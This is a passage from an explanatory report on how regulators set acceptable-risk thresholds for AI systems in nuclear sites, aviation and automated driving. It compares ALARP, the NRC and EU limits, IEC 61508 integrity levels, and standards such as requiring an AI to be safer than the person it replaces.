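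The comparison with everyday radiation is weaker than it looks. At a risk of 5% per sievert, 0.02 mSv carries a risk of one in a million, exactly the lower boundary. The government still assumes that risk is proportional to dose, which makes the benefit of removing 0.02 mSv tiny but not zero. By the same arithmetic, 2.6 mSv carries a risk of 1.3 in 10,000, which ONR would call unacceptable if a nuclear site imposed it on its neighbours. The better argument for reform is that money spent on reducing a one-in-a-million risk could remove much larger risks elsewhere.

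ONR's draft principles already partly address the complaint. They raise the dose level for people off the site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and for site employees who don't work directly with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. ONR justifies the new figures by the accuracy of dose measurements, actual doses around sites and existing radiation law. At 5% per sievert, 0.1 mSv is a risk of five in a million, so the off-site level no longer matches the one-in-a-million boundary that ONR has kept for deaths from accidents.

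An independent expert panel was supposed to settle how the nuclear sector should apply the three regions and report by June 2026. The government excluded the legal dose limits and the framework itself from the panel's remit. ONR still hadn't received the panel's findings when it published its draft on 27 July, and said it would update the risk framework once it had, so the draft figures may change before the final edition. A separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel, first met in July. Its job is to check that the reforms happen, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026).

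Campaigners critical of the reform complained in *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025) that the Taskforce's interim report made assertions without presenting evidence for them. Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), by two academics at the University of Sussex, accuses the government of playing down safety risks. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* raises a more specific legal concern, that treating caution as inefficiency shifts the starting point from which regulators judge what is proportionate.

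The two proposals would affect an AI system quite differently. Automatically accepting risks below one in a million wouldn't help the people who clear the jams, whose risk is 600 times higher. But more would depend on any operator's claim of a very low failure rate, because the claim would be enough for the risk to be accepted, and testing can't confirm rates that low. The change to gross disproportion would directly affect the glovebox. The £30,000 gripper is compulsory under the present test, but under the Taskforce's test, whether it is required would depend on how much weight each consideration carries.

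### American limits on added risk

Other regulators limit the remaining risk differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a licensed nuclear plant. Its main measure is how much a change adds to the yearly chance of core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats.

| Added chance of core damage per year | NRC's usual position |
|---|---|
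| Less than 1 in a million | Will consider the change, normally without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Will consider it if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Will not normally consider it |

This applies to the earlier example of an AI that cut turbine maintenance, which led to one more failed reactor shutdown every 20,000 years. If every failed shutdown damaged the core, the increase in core damage frequency would be five times the NRC's usual maximum. If one in ten did, the increase would be 5 in a million a year, which the NRC would consider at a plant with a low total core damage frequency. If one in 100 did, the increase would count as very small.

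The assessor needs to know only how often the turbine trips with and without the AI, not how often the AI gives bad advice, though counting enough trips takes years. The NRC also considers the cumulative effect of successive changes, which matters if a plant adopts twenty AI tools that each add slightly less than one in a million to the risk.

### European limits for vehicles and AI

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The limit comes from accident data for ordinary vehicles, so it is indirectly based on how safely people drive.

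To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this limit, a company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. The company therefore can't show this before launch with road tests alone, and has to combine them with simulation and an analysis of the system's design.

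The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. For high-risk AI systems, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, control the ones it can't eliminate, and inform and train users. The risk that remains, both from each hazard and overall, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

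ALARP takes the cost of a safety measure into account, but the Act's "technically feasible" test doesn't. Read literally, the Act would require the £50,000 second switch if it could be built into the system's design, however small the benefit. On the other hand, an inspector can use ONR's upper limits to reject a system, while a provider under the Act can defend a high remaining risk by arguing that it is acceptable for the system's purpose.

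The Act's original timetable set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A provider should check which timetable is in force for its type of system. The British weld and glovebox sites would fall outside the Act unless they supplied or used their systems in the EU.

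### Integrity levels

Engineers who design safety equipment often work to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, such as the glovebox's force switch. It grades these functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The required failure rate depends on how often the function is needed.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
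|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The AI orders an unsafe movement ten times a year, so the last column applies to the switch. To limit breaches to one in 100 years, the switch can have about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, which is at the strict end of level 1. A limit of one breach in 1,000 years would need level 2.

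An hourly failure rate for the switch is useful when nobody knows how often the AI fails. Suppose the switch fails only by breaking down, and the site stops the robot after any breach and repairs the switch. Then each breakdown can lead to at most one breach, however often the AI misbehaves. This limit doesn't apply to flaws in the switch's design. If the arm can move too fast for the switch to react, the switch misses every movement that fast. Until tests have ruled out such flaws, it is safer to use the earlier calculation, which assumes the switch misses a fixed share of movements.

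A low failure rate alone isn't enough to reach a level. The standard also sets out how developers should specify, write and check the software, with stricter methods at higher levels. Many of those methods don't work for a model that learned its behaviour from data. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI components into three classes. The first covers components that developers can build and check under existing standards. The second covers components for which those standards fall short, but engineers can identify other methods that make up the difference, such as monitoring or a conventional back-up. The third covers components for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A small decision tree would probably belong in the first class. The weld reader arguably belongs in the second,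 and a language model that controls the glovebox arm would be hard to place anywhere but the third. The report gives guidance only, and a follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements.

### Judging an AI with an unknown failure rate

Some of these criteria work without a failure rate for the AI, because the assessor can measure something else or assume the worst.

| Criterion | If the AI's failure rate is unknown |
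|---|---|
| Yearly dose and risk of each worker in normal operation | Usable; the site measures doses and counts jams |
| ONR's limits on accident frequency | Usable if the assessor assumes the AI fails and the other safeguards still meet the limit |
| Gross disproportion | Usable against the operator, who can't show that a safeguard is worth too little |
| NRC's limits on added core damage | Usable only if the AI's effect shows up in something countable, such as turbine trips |
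| EU figure for automated vehicles | Not usable directly; it needs a measured or well-supported death rate |
| AI Act's test of acceptable remaining risk | Usable, but the result depends on the judgement of whoever applies it |
| Integrity levels | Usable for the conventional safeguards around the AI, not for the AI itself |

If the glovebox meets ONR's limits even on the assumption that the AI always fails, the operator has made the case, and better data about the AI can only improve it. If it doesn't meet them, that doesn't show that the robot is dangerous, because ONR wants realistic estimates for comparison with its limits and nobody expects the AI to get every movement wrong. The operator then has to strengthen the other safeguards until the glovebox meets the limits on that assumption, or collect enough evidence to justify a less pessimistic one.

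The first route is harder for the weld reader. If it cleared every film, the pressure test would let through ten of the 100 bad welds a year, compared with one when inspectors read the films. Suppose the plant's designers had shown that the site can tolerate two a year. Since the pressure test misses one bad weld in ten, the reader could miss up to 20% of defects, and a test on known defects could confirm a miss rate below 20% with only 14 films and no misses. It is therefore worth working out the tolerable level before testing starts, because showing that the AI is good enough may take far less evidence than measuring how good it is.

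## Must the AI be safer than the person it replaces?

ONR's limits on how often a glovebox may break are the same whoever does the work. Many other safety rules require a new system to be at least as safe as what it replaces, without setting a numerical limit. These rules differ on who or what the new system should be compared with, and on whether a gain for some people can make up for a loss to others.

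### Rules that compare the new with the old

The French rule for metros, trams and similar systems is *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), or "overall at least equivalent". Article 3 of the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) requires the overall safety of passengers, operating staff and third parties to be, in translation, "at least equivalent to the existing level of safety" or to the level that comparable systems achieve. Engineers must also consider experience and changes in good practice, so a new tram can't simply match the safety of one from 1990.

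STRMTG, the state agency that oversees these systems, limits what "overall" can include. According to its *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), an operator can't offset a higher risk of derailments or fires, which could hurt many people at once, by hitting fewer pedestrians. The operator also can't count the road deaths that a new tram line prevents by taking people out of their cars, because the poor safety of cars would then become an excuse for building less safe trams.

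An operator who proves a driverless shuttle or lorry safe by comparison can't use a human-driven bus as the reference. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) calls for comparison with another automated system that has at least two years of service and a good record. If no comparable system exists, the operator can do a detailed safety study instead.

Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission to write rules for automated driving. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), accepts licensing automated driving systems only if doing so promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", or "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, the commission does not consider unavoidable remaining risks a reason to keep the technology off the road. It set no minimum size for the safety gain.

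In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, proposes "equivalent" as the standard. The department considered a higher standard, but nobody has defined what that would mean. A higher standard could also add to the requirements of a planned United Nations regulation that uses nearly the same wording as the British Act, and so delay the vehicles and their benefits.

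The "careful and competent" standard is stricter than "average", because average drivers include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers crash 40% less often than average. A self-driving car that crashes 20% less often than average would save lives if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would fail the British test.

The department decided against a numerical target because British fleets will be too small at first to give statistically significant results, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road. Instead, it drafted ten principles about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, adapting to the weather and responding safely to the emergency services. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for use on automated vehicles.

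A driving test is weaker evidence of safe driving for an AI than for a person, because an AI may handle one situation well and a similar one badly. Tests of behaviour and tests of outcomes can also give conflicting results. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but those that drove into closed freeway lanes broke at least two of the draft principles.

### Flying with one pilot awake

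Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps, with more automation to help. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the second pilot's jobs one by one in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, the contractors' study behind that conclusion. One job is to notice when the other pilot falls ill. In a simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. A colleague can also spot sweating or odd decisions and ask questions. Existing sensors were less accurate. Another job is to check decisions. In a simulator test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected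 the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

Waking the second pilot does not solve the problem immediately, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has about 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

The finding doesn't show that the arrangement is less safe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, so the study could not count those systems toward its safety. EASA placed the burden of proof on those who wanted the change. It also plans to develop the new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots first, so engineers can learn from experience before anyone leaves the controls.

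### A number for the equipment, a licence for the pilot

Aviation has a much stricter numerical standard for equipment. The American regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), limits each kind of catastrophic failure to once in a billion flight hours and doesn't allow a single fault to cause one. Crew action can reduce the effects of a failure but can't take the place of sound design.

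The one-in-a-billion limit comes from accident history. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guide, aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore set a target of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They assumed about 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the target, or one per billion flight hours.

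Pilots have no such target, but they need licences, training and regular checks. The FAA's proposed rule *System Safety Assessments* (Federal Register, 2022) classed a crew member's mistake as an "error" that might cause a failure but does not count as one. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, the 1988 guidance that the 2024 version replaced, described calculating the probability of crew errors as infeasible. Manufacturers still analyse these errors, and GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) gives an industry method for doing so. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, routinely assign probabilities to human errors.

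The difference causes problems when a machine takes over a pilot's task. Rutten and colleagues put the chance that an older airline pilot suddenly becomes completely incapacitated at about one in a million, without stating a period. If that is the chance per flight hour, and the aircraft crashes whenever nobody notices, a second pilot who missed one case in 100 would allow one crash per 100 million hours. A machine with the same miss rate would allow ten times the equipment limit of one crash per billion hours. To meet that limit, it could miss no more than one case in 1,000.

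The equipment limit would rule out a machine five times better than the pilot. But judging everything the machine does by the pilot's record would be too lenient, because the machine can also fail in ways the pilot could not. For example, it could wrongly classify a healthy pilot as collapsed and take over the controls.

A sensible answer is to compare the machine with the person when it fails to prevent a harm that the person used to prevent, and to apply the equipment limit when it creates a new danger. In the weld example, the machine's missed defects should be compared with those of human inspectors. In the glovebox, an arm that breaks the wall through its own movement should have to meet the equipment limit.

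### Reasons to demand more from the AI

Uncertainty is the best reason for a stricter standard, since an AI with a good test score may have weaknesses that nobody has found. One way to allow for this is to require the whole plausible range of the AI's failure rate to be below the human rate. The weld reader would fail after missing five defects in 100, because its range reaches 11%, but would pass after missing ten in 200, because the larger test narrows the range. The extra strictness therefore shrinks as evidence builds up.

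The AI may equally be better than its test results suggest, as critics can point out. But a site can keep using its inspectors while it collects more films, whereas a bad weld may stay in service for decades. The margin doesn't cover conditions that were absent from the tests, so operators also need limits on where the AI may work.

Another argument is that copies of an AI fail together. With the AI, the 20 weld sites would miss fewer defects on average but could miss 1,000 in a bad year. The French ban on trading derailments against pedestrian accidents gives this concern some legal weight. STRMTG justifies the ban by the severity of derailments and the public's aversion to them.

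Large accidents deserve a separate limit because they can do extra damage, such as overwhelming hospitals or closing a whole service. This holds even though each victim loses the same whether ten people die in one accident or in ten. Requiring a lower average wouldn't limit large accidents, because an AI that missed only 50 defects in a normal year could still miss 1,000 after a faulty update.

People also lose control when a machine takes over. The Ethics Commission asked how far people should surrender themselves to their own technology, and opposed making automated driving compulsory just because it is safer. Safety law already treats risks that people did not choose more strictly. In Britain, for example, the upper risk limit for the public is a tenth of the limit for workers. But pedestrians have no control over human drivers either. The argument from loss of control is strongest for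 the drivers themselves, and they keep their control as long as they can choose to drive.

Responsibility may become harder to assign. A court can judge a driver who kills someone, but when a car drives itself, the Ethics Commission expects responsibility to move to manufacturers, operators and the authorities that make the rules. It compares such systems to airbags, arguing that a death caused by faulty inflation is still a wrong, but that the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent it.

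When an AI replaces a person, a family might face a death for which nobody has to answer. Governments can address this with insurance, compensation and a named company that must investigate each case. Requiring the AI to be twice as safe would make such deaths rarer, but it wouldn't make anyone answerable for them. A company can also face sanctions that no individual driver faces, such as California's freeway ban on Waymo.

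Finally, the AI will harm people whom a human would have spared. If the AI clears a weld that an inspector would have rejected, anyone hurt when the weld fails can truthfully say that human inspection would have protected them.

The Ethics Commission argued that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Before an accident, nobody knows who the victims will be, so each person has reason to want the lower risk. The commission compared this with vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. If the same reasoning is extended to a whole technology, it makes new victims acceptable when everyone's risk falls, but doesn't justify them when some group's risk rises.

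Of the five arguments, only uncertainty supports a higher overall standard, and only until better evidence arrives. The others support more specific protections.

### Reasons to accept a modest gain early

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled road deaths in the United States over several decades. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, waiting never saved a significant number of lives in the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

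A simplified example shows where this result comes from. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers are ready now, and cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years. If everyone switches at once, using the first cars saves 100 lives a year, or 1,000 before the better cars arrive. If experience on the road also makes the better cars ready a year sooner, that saves another 800 lives.

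The argument holds only if the early cars speed up progress, or at least don't slow it. If a scandal took the first cars off the road and held up the better ones, 900 more people would die for each year of delay, so a 13-month delay would cancel the whole gain. The record so far is mixed, since Cruise's driverless taxis never returned after their 2023 accident but Waymo went on expanding.

Whether a modest safety gain reduces crashes also depends on whom the machine replaces. Suppose self-driving cars crash 10% less often than the average driver, but mostly replace professional drivers, who crash 40% less often than average. Crashes on the journeys those professionals would have driven would then rise by half (0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5). A "careful and competent" standard guards against this, because a car that meets it should be at least as safe as nearly anyone it replaces.

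Waiting also does much less harm in some fields than in others. In the glovebox example, the robot with its own force sensor saves 24 person-mSv a year, or about 0.0012 expected deaths, so waiting ten years would lead to about 0.012 expected deaths. The weld site would let an extra 0.5 bad welds a year into service while it waited, and it could use that time to run the AI on the same films without acting on the results. RAND's argument is weak for a nuclear site that already has few accidents, though it is strong for roads, where human drivers kill so many people.

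### How much safer the public wants machines to be

In a 2019 survey, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu described traffic risks of different sizes to 499 people, some from human drivers and some from self-driving cars, and asked whether they would accept them. People were less willing to tolerate the same risk from self-driving cars. The researchers calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally tolerable. The risk would have to be about one hundredth of the present traffic risk for half the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

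By Waymo's own figure of 82% fewer injury crashes, its cars are about five and a half times as safe as human drivers, which would pass the lower test. By the more cautious estimate of 68%, they are about three times as safe, which would fail. The hypothetical weld reader, twice as good as the inspectors, would also fail, and rejecting it would leave the site missing ten defects a year instead of five.

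There are good reasons not to turn such answers directly into law. Few people can intuitively grasp the difference between risks of one in 100,000 and one in a million, so the answers may depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question. People may also choose differently when offered a cheap driverless taxi than they say they would in a survey. Michael Nees, a psychologist who also surveyed drivers in 2019, found that most considered themselves safer than average and wanted self-driving cars to be safer than themselves. Someone who overrates their own driving will ask for a safer car than they need to be better off.

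British evidence shows less extreme demands. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. People who answer consultations aren't a random sample, and some opponents wanted a higher standard while others doubted that machines could meet this one. Participants in six public workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport gave the standard moderate support. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard, and they usually described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics.

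The department also cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, in which many respondents did not treat safety as a priority. Even so, a standard above "careful and competent" could raise support significantly. Telling people about the cars' safety features worked better than telling them about human error.

Public demands for extra safety still matter to a regulator, since people who distrust a machine won't use it, even if it is safer than a person. But these are partly demands for explanation and accountability, and a regulator could meet some of those without setting a stricter safety threshold.

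### Halving deaths while more cyclists die

Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, 100 of them cyclists, and driverless cars would cut the total to 500 but raise cyclist deaths to 150. There is no sign of this in Waymo's figures, which show 82% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists. But a different system could be excellent at avoiding other cars and poor at predicting bicycles, and this would not be visible in the total.

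| Standard | Result for this system |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver overall | Passes, because only the total counts |
| Four to five times as safe | Fails, because halving deaths makes it only twice as safe |
| German "positive balance of risks" | Passes on the total, but fails if every road user's risk has to fall |
| British draft principles | Depends on the meaning of "disproportionate" |
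| French GAME | Unclear, because cyclists count as third parties alongside other road users whose risk falls |
| EASA's comparison, applied to each part of the driving task | Fails, because the system is worse than people at avoiding cyclists |

The British draft contains the most direct protection, calling for "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department's explanation of this principle is stronger, saying that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. A 50% rise in cyclist deaths would clearly contradict the explanation, but under the principle itself a company could argue that 50 extra deaths are proportionate to the 550 it prevents among everyone else. The transport secretary has to give the principles particular regard, but no single principle is an automatic veto.

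Transport safety councils have raised this concern before. PACTS (2024), a British council, drew attention to the government's plan for a fairness principle to protect vulnerable road users. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), its European counterpart, ETSC, criticised an expert report written for the European Commission for not taking a stronger stance on the safety baseline.

The argument for early adoption supports allowing the cars, since a ban would lead to 11 other deaths for every cyclist it saved. But the cyclists bear the added risk without having agreed to it, while other people get the benefit. A stricter standard protects them only if it applies to each group separately. A system five times as safe overall would cause 200 deaths a year, and 150 of the people killed could still be cyclists.

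Instead of fully approving or banning the cars, the regulator could allow them only on roads with few cyclists until they improve. If those roads accounted for 60% of the benefit and 10% of the extra cyclist deaths, the cars would save 330 other people a year, but five more cyclists would die. The company would also have a strong commercial reason to fix the fault. If a better sensor or a lower speed limit near cycle lanes could prevent the five deaths, the ALARP reasoning that British nuclear sites follow would require that measure unless its cost were grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

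To enforce any such condition, the regulator has to measure risk per mile cycled as well as deaths, because deaths can fall while cycling becomes more dangerous. If the streets felt so dangerous that people cycled half as much, annual cyclist deaths would fall from 100 to 75 even if the risk per mile rose by 50%.
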